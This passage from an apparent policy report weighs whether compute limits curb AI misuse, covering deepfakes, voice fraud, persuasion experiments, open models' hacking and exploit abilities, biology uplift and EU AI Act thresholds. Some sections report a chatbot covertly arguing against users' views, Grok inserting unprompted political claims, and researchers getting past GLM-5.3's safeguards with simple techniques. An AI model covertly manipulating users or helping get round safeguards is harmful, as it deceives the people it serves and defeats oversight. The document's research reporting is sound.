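In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, estimates how much compute deepfake, voice fraud and disinformation campaigns need. Puri first averaged the scores of over 5,000 language models on six tests, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. For each date, Puri took every model that had passed a given average and recorded the size of a fairly small one, at the 25th percentile. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year, when the top score was 52%. Puri concedes that developers may have tuned their models to these tests. None of the six tests involves writing a scam email.

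Puri then modelled four campaigns on past cases:

| Campaign | Past case | Work for the AI | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | In 2015, criminals posing as employees took over $46 million from the network company Ubiquiti | 2,500–25,000 emails | 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
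| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a 2019 app, had over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Voice fraud | Phone scams that use a cloned voice | A spoken reply each time the victim speaks | 1–2 seconds per reply |

Puri split each campaign into text, image and audio tasks, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each task took on a V100, the older Nvidia chip. The speed that a campaign needs is

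speed = (FLOP for text + images + transcription + speech) / T

where T is the time allowed. Nobody knows exactly how long the emails would be or how large a model the criminals would use, so Puri ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws each unknown at random from a plausible range, many times over, and records the spread of results. The language models ranged from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results and stretched the range tenfold in both directions, upwards for tasks left out of the model, such as researching the victims, and downwards for more efficient software.

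Ten V100s would provide more compute than the upper bound for any of the campaigns, and Puri says they cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. A single V100 or M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, would cover a large part of each range, and the United States doesn't restrict exports of either chip.

The disinformation campaign needs between 2.5 and 10 million tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or between 25 seconds and 25 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. Generating text usually uses a chip less fully than that, but the job is still tiny. Puri gives GPT-4's price in early 2023 as $120 per million tokens and GPT-4.1's as about 15 times lower, or $8. Buying the text instead would therefore have cost $300 to $1,200 in early 2023 and $20 to $80 at the later price.

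Voice fraud is harder because the system has only a second or two to transcribe what the victim said, write 10 to 30 tokens and speak them. A chip normally reads all of a model's weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 60 gigabytes, so a 30-token reply requires reading 1,800 gigabytes. Memory speed matters more here than arithmetic, and a smaller or compressed model reduces the amount of data read in proportion.

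Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, but expects they will soon be able to, if they can't already. There is some evidence that they can. In experiments Puri cites, people spotted fake faces and synthetic speech from small models only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation covers only making the content. In the email case, Puri assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, which is surely the hardest part. The disinformation case leaves out the cost of 13,000 accounts. The people behind the Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit tweets also did all this before modern language models existed. Puri shows convincingly that AI could now do the writing for very little, but these two cases are poor evidence that a lack of compute ever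 stopped anyone.

### Why a lower limit would not separate harmful from ordinary use

If small amounts of compute are enough to do harm, a government might think of lowering its limits. Puri tested this idea by estimating the compute behind five ordinary jobs:

| Job | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day of email for phishing at a 1,000-person company | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
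| Recognising objects during four hours of driving by an autonomous car | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that every one of these jobs needs more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of business and research. The first half of that doesn't fit Puri's own inputs. The disinformation campaign, at 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, needs far more than the call centre or the phishing filter, and about as much as the car or the protein study. Only the recommendation engine clearly needs more. (The figure for the phishing filter also looks too low. A thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million tokens, while Puri used 800,000. The larger number gives about 10¹⁶ FLOP.)

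Still, harmful and ordinary jobs need similar amounts of compute, so no limit on the amount can block one without also blocking the other. Puri accepts that limits on compute would restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, but argues that a campaign can do serious damage without being large. Puri's example is the Brexit tweets, which some people think influenced the vote, but Puri gives no measurement of how many votes they changed.

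### How much a better model adds

For political persuasion, researchers have measured what a larger model is worth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short arguments about ten American political issues. They recruited 25,982 adults, showed most of them one message each, and compared their opinions with those of people who had read nothing. The first equation they fitted was

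effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9 billion)

where N is the number of parameters and the effect is in percentage points. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points, and each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9.

Most of that gain came from the bottom of the range, where models produced broken sentences or off-topic text. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading models at the time. A curve that flattens fitted the data better than the equation above. It predicts that a model ten times larger than the assumed size of the leading ones would gain less than one point. Size mattered much less once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, and the leading models already scored the maximum on both. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those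 written by people.

A low-compute model is therefore good enough to write a propaganda post. The preprint of the same study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reports that 10,000 ordinary training examples were enough to make a downloaded model as persuasive as a version that Meta had fine-tuned extensively. The researchers did not train any model specifically to persuade, and they warn that the ceiling on persuasiveness could therefore be higher than the one they found.

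*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 models and 707 issues. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Ten times more training compute was associated with only 1.59 extra points of opinion change, while two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Using personal information about the user added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones but, unlike the British study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages either.

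In the British experiments, researchers used a stronger model to make Llama 3.1-8B, which runs on a laptop, more persuasive. The small model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a copy of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations with participants, chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with an early version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little compute could build highly persuasive systems, but a propagandist using this method would also need the stronger model and a lot of data that is expensive to collect.

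There is newer evidence that more capable models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Less than a year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found newer chatbots more persuasive than the advertisements. On one immigration question, a chatbot raised support by 20.3 points and an advertisement by 13.5. The researchers attribute the improvement to recent gains in the models' general ability.

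That may be right, but training compute doesn't predict the ranking. Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, yet it was generally the least persuasive of the models compared. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much, with medians of at least 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 or fewer in the 2025 experiments. The extra length alone could explain some of the apparent improvement.

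### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the harm for which access to a small model matters most. An offender who wants to humiliate someone needs a photograph of the victim but doesn't need to gain anyone's trust, and the image can do damage even when everyone knows it is fake. In 2019, DeepNude used a lightweight network that ran on ordinary hardware. Its creators' original download page is long gone, but Puri reports that copies still circulate.

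The best counts are of child sexual abuse material and come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes it. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). But the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440 (IWF, *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels*, 2026). If both counts use the same definitions, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,590, and video accounts for all of the growth.

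Counting reports gives a third growth rate. The charity confirmed 491 reports containing AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2025, up 154% from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can cover a single picture or a whole website, so the number of reports needn't rise in step with the amount of material. AI material is still a small part of what the charity sees, appearing in about 0.16% of the 311,610 confirmed reports in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. The share is higher among videos, at about 5% of the 63,682 that analysts confirmed as criminal, a total given in the charity's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

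These figures are unusual because they certainly involve AI, since analysts counted only material they judged to be AI-generated. They don't show how much such material exists, because analysts find more when they look harder or in new places. But changes in how they search can't easily explain an increase from 13 videos to 3,440. Much more likely, offenders already wanted such videos but previously had no tool that could make them.

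Another series comes closer to counting victims. Report Remove, a service that the charity runs with the helpline Childline, lets British under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In 2025, 397 reports included images that the child believed were faked, and 420 did in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The monthly rate therefore doubled. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports involved illegal material, and a notice from ESCB, *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of*, gives 268 for the first six months of 2026.

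The children judged whether an image was fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. The service only began asking about fakes in 2025, so the new question may explain some of the increase. Even so, about a fifth of the 1,894 submissions in 2025 involved suspected fakes, so they are a substantial part of the problem for young people in Britain. The evidence for adults is thinner. Bengio and colleagues call the misuse of AI for intimate images, scams and blackmail well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

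### Voice and video fraud

The FBI's complaint centre counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, as PYMNTS reported in *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. It received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the losses.

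Whether a complaint mentions AI is weak evidence of whether AI caused the loss. Many victims never learn that a voice or photograph was synthetic, and the FBI accepts that its figure may be too low. Other complaints may mention AI only because, for example, a fake investment scheme advertised an AI trading system. Losses from all internet crime rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all of the counted AI-related losses, and there had been none the year before, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

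Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, about 70% of the AI-related losses, iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Losses from all investment fraud, with or without AI, were $8.6 billion. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says these schemes are often long cons in which the criminal persuades the victim to invest more and more. Calls in the cloned voice of a grandchild in trouble get more attention, and AARP, which represents older Americans, cites them as an example of AI fraud. Older people lost $352 million in cases that mentioned AI, but that figure covers every kind of scheme.

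Email fraud against companies is a useful test of whether better and cheaper AI increases fraud, because it depends on writing and language models write well. Puri cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to it in 2023 as a sign of the threat. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, puts the 2025 figure at $3 billion. Reported losses rose only slightly while models got much better and far cheaper, which suggests that the cost of a well-written email was not what limited this fraud. This doesn't prove that AI is useless to the criminals, because companies may have improved their defences in the meantime.

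The commercial statistics that Puri cites are weaker. SlashNext, which sold phishing protection, reported a 1,265% increase in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT was released during that period, but many other things changed too, and the figure doesn't show who or what wrote the emails. In a survey by McAfee, which sells security software, 25% of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri's appendix misreports this as a fraud "affecting ~25% of Americans". If each person knew the experiences of 50 others and victims were spread evenly, a true rate of about 0.6% would produce that 25%. People who get such a call also can't reliably tell a voice clone from a human impersonator or a bad line.

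### Influence operations and the shortage of attention

Hackenburg and colleagues note that OpenAI has confirmed that several state actors used its models to build and run covert influence operations. But we can't tell from the number of operations how many people read the output, let alone whether it changed anyone's vote.

Most experiments on AI persuasion don't settle this either, because the researchers pay participants for their attention. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, people who talked with the chatbot about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who talked with one about a neutral topic. This is a large effect on real behaviour, although signing a petition takes little effort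 and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a paid survey may be getting anyone to have the conversation.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change users' political views. They built a chatbot and had thousands of American voters use it for ordinary tasks for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

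Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point with the covert argument and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of its users had come across the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the site. By the end, 40% still hadn't come across it. This explains only part of the result, because even among people who did hear the argument, the effect was about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a debate. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were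 less willing to recommend it.

These conditions favour a propagandist, who would rarely control an assistant that people use every day. The researchers also chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. But they deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions mild and did not train the model to persuade, and they note that even a tiny effect could matter in a close election. A company that pushed harder would get its message more exposure but run a greater risk of getting caught. For example, in May 2025 Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the press soon reported it.

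### What offenders run short of

If computing is cheap, something else must limit these harms. The limits differ a good deal between them. The table gives a rough judgement, based on the cases above, of how much each one holds offenders back:

| Harm | Accounts and distribution | Audience trust | Payment channels | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Little | Not at all | Only in extortion | Little |
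| Voice fraud against families | Little | Some | A lot | Some |
| Investment fraud | Some | A lot | A lot | Some |
| Email fraud against companies | A lot | Some | A lot | A lot |
| Disinformation | A lot | A lot | Not at all | Some |

Accounts are a large part of the cost of a disinformation campaign. The Brexit network posted about five tweets per account. Even at ten cents each, 13,000 accounts would cost $1,300, at least sixteen times as much as buying the text from GPT-4.1. Platforms that make accounts harder to create, or remove them faster, raise the cost of a campaign far more than any change in the price of AI would. For email fraud, the scarce resource is a real employee's account, and getting into one takes skill or a careless victim.

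Reaching people costs even more. In the 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues estimated that changing one voter's mind costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting voters to pay attention. The chatbots in their experiments typically wrote fewer than 300 words, or about 400 tokens, which costs a third of a cent at GPT-4.1's price. Even if only one conversation in ten works, the model's output accounts for about three cents of the $48 to $74, so making it free would barely lower the total. They also found that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale up, since a campaign can buy more advertisements but can't make people chat.

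Voice-cloning fraud exploits trust that a family already has, whereas a fake news account has to build an audience that believes it. This is why voice cloning is so useful to criminals, and why it loses most of its usefulness when families agree to call back on a known number. Investment fraud falls in between, because the criminal has to earn a stranger's trust over weeks. That used to take a great deal of human labour, so AI probably does relieve a labour shortage here.

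Fraudsters also need a way to receive the money they steal. According to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026), cryptocurrency was involved in $11.3 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which is more than half of the total. A bank or exchange can stop a theft by delaying a suspicious transfer, whether a person or a model wrote the script. But payment controls do nothing about a deepfake that a classmate makes out of spite, and very little about state propaganda.

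### Which harms compute ever limited

The cost of running a model has not limited text-based fraud or propaganda since good chatbots became available. If a criminal's side of a long con took 100,000 tokens, generating it would have cost $12 at GPT-4's price in early 2023 and 80 cents at GPT-4.1's. The average loss in the complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000.

Training compute did once limit automated long cons and live voice fraud, because nobody could automate a convincing conversation at any price until some company had paid for a large enough training run. That limit disappeared for criminals when companies began to sell access to such models and publish their weights. It disappeared more recently for realistic video, and the jump in abuse videos between 2024 and 2025 is the best evidence in any of these counts that a technical limit had been holding offenders back. For still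 images, the limit was gone by 2019 at the latest. Mass posting and email fraud never depended on training compute, since people carried out both on a large scale without generative AI.

Further gains in efficiency will do little to make fake photographs, phishing emails or propaganda posts easier to produce. They matter more for fake video and live speech, which still require a fairly powerful computer. Once people can easily run those models at home, hosting companies will also lose the chance to refuse requests.

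## Cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the strongest models still matter

Controlling frontier compute can do very little about text scams, propaganda and fake photographs, which need only adequate output. Breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon is much harder, so a better model might turn a failed attempt into a successful one. Controlling compute could still delay harms like these. Several groups have now roughly measured the delay for cyberattacks. There is less evidence for biology, and some of the most relevant biological tools never needed much compute.

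### Short tasks and long attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models in July 2026. The comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

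The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in programs. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who has never worked in security, and the hardest eight require more than ten years in the field. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

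The second test used simulated networks. In the main one, called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the overall lag at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

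Later in July, Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, got further. UK AISI / CAISI, a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two finished six and seven times out of ten. Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and models had only one try at each, these results would imply a success rate per step of about 93% for K3 and 98–99% for the best two.

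AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The networks also had no human defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. K3's single success shows that a freely available model can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once it is inside, but it is poor evidence that the model could take over a bank's network.

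The open models were also much cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved. An attacker who can try thousands of targets may prefer the cheaper model even if it fails more often.

### Three measurements of the same gap

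CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, seems at first to contradict AISI, because it places GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI gave a different estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, a lag of six to seven months on cyber (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

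| Tester | Open model | Closed models with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on networks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | About 4–5 months |

CAISI and AISI agree about which older model GLM-5.2 resembles. CAISI's verdict is harsher because it compares GLM-5.2 with the best models available in July. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack, or exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

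Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's mainly because Mantell and Stewart count back from October, when they were writing, while AISI counts back from the open model's release. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind. Neither method is wrong, since AISI's measures how quickly open models catch up and Epoch AI's measures how old the best freely available capability is.

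The three results support each other less than they seem to, because they share tests. The version of its cyber index that Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes both AISI's tasks and ExploitBench.

A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI warned in July that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

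GLM-5.3 repeated much of it within weeks. It scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the newest closed models. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that in Zhipu's own comparison, GLM-5.3 and the later Mythos 5 both scored about 84% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The ExploitBench result is more informative because Epoch AI considers CyberGym scores too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

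Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the whole improvement to more reinforcement learning and new synthetic training tasks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A compute governance rule that covered only new pre-training runs would have missed the largest recent gain in the hacking ability of freely available models.

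### From better models to actual attacks

The strongest models have a clearer lead in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is uncertain because companies were also spending far more on the search.

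Open models can now exploit some real software too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute once the groundwork was done, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox project as a whole, and about as much again on Chrome without success.

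No hosting company's safeguards stopped them. This is consistent with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop exploits in ten test tasks. A criminal might therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

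If all this were already causing a surge in attacks, there should be some sign of it in counts of vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can use. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the security firm VulnCheck had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

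A steady 1.4% share of twice as many flaws means that the number exploited has also doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. Google, which uses a much narrower count, recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The yearly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers exploiting already public flaws faster, and think AI may be helping them.

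Other evidence suggests that defenders have gained more so far. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by major organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Many came from companies searching their own software, and defenders usually benefit when the owner finds a flaw first.

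Polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But GLM-5.3's weights came out only around the end of August, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies. In late October, a run of critical disclosures became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though Lambert's best guess is that much of the activity is people hurrying to repair the internet. It is too early to say how many successful attacks the open models have caused.

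### Biological tools that need little compute

Two kinds of AI matter for biological weapons. General language models can explain methods and help with problems. Biological design tools are trained on data such as protein structures or DNA sequences. They predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink argues that language models mainly increase the number of people who could cause harm, while design tools mainly increase the worst harm that skilled people could cause.

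Design tools can be small because their task is narrow. A model that predicts protein shapes doesn't also have to write essays or code. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could repeat the first AlphaFold's training, which took 10²⁰ FLOP, in about three days, for around $200 at $3 an hour. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a million times higher than that, so it would not cover such a model.

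President Biden's executive order tried to address this by setting a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would have covered some newer tools, such as Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. But even the lower threshold was a thousand times what the first AlphaFold needed. A threshold of 10²⁰ would cover university projects that run for a weekend on one rented chip, and the number of operations still wouldn't distinguish a tool for designing vaccines from a dangerous one.

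These tools are also easy to access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. So limits on frontier compute hardly delay their spread. The main obstacle is that a user has to know what to ask for, judge whether the answer makes sense, and make and test the result in a laboratory. General models that can operate other software may help with the first two.

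### How much general models help novices

General models can already answer many written questions about practical biology. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether beginners could benefit from that knowledge. Participants worked on eight sets of written or computer-based problems, some with language models and others with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest set. Those with models were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so the novices weren't getting all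 the help the models could give.

The results were very different when novices had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks represented the skills needed to produce a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet.

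Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, far too few to detect a modest benefit. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimate that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit. The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already had some training.

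The gap between the two studies makes sense, because a written answer can't give someone manual skill, and a beginner may not notice a mistake that a model could have explained. An attacker also has to obtain materials, produce enough of an agent without an accident or contamination, keep it effective and deliver it to victims. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, premises and trained scientists, yet its biological weapons programme failed, as Danzig, Sageman and colleagues describe in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Advice from a good model might have prevented some of its errors, but the sect would still have needed people, equipment and time.

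Even so, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those safeguards protect only the closed models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

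CAISI's scores suggest that the strongest models have a smaller lead in scientific knowledge than in hacking. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%, while on ExploitBench, a hacking test, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Both GPQA scores are near the maximum, which could hide a real difference. On FrontierScience, a harder set of olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83%.

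### How long the lead lasts

The table gives a rough judgement of how long an ability stays with the leading closed models before anyone can download it.

| Ability | Delay after the first closed release |
|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| Long attacks on weakly defended networks | About 7 months |
| Designing molecules with small specialised tools | None |
| Advice to novices in biology, at the level of mid-2025 | Already over |
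| Advice to novices in biology, at the level of today's best models | Unmeasured, perhaps 4–7 months |

The entry for mid-2025 advice is based on CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matches the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that is newer than any the novices in the laboratory trial could use. For the last row, nobody has published a direct comparison of open and closed models in biology, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. The lags for general models would be some months longer if counted from the end of training rather than release.

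Compute accounts for only part of these delays, since the leaders also have better data and more experienced engineers. Still, the delays are about as long as one would expect from compute alone. At Ho's central rate of progress, Anthropic's tenfold lead in compute spending over Zhipu and MiniMax amounts to a lead of about a year, and distillation might shorten that by almost six months, leaving a lag of about half a year.

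By the same arithmetic, cutting a follower's compute by two-thirds would lengthen the delay by about six months at Ho's rate, or by a year if efficiency improves only threefold annually. For hacking, that could double the time defenders have to repair their software. For biological weapons, it would matter much less, because small design tools would still be available and the laboratory work would be just as difficult.

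## Why a fixed compute threshold drifts away from the risk

The main AI laws now in force use compute to decide which models need attention, not to ration it. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of operations has to test it, report on it and keep it secure. But that number stays the same while methods improve, so a capability that once took enough compute to pass the threshold soon takes less. Budgets also grow, and models that are no longer especially capable pass it easily.

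### The figures in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators then classify the model as one with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must then test the model (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware. Providers of open-weight models in this class have the same duties.

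A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

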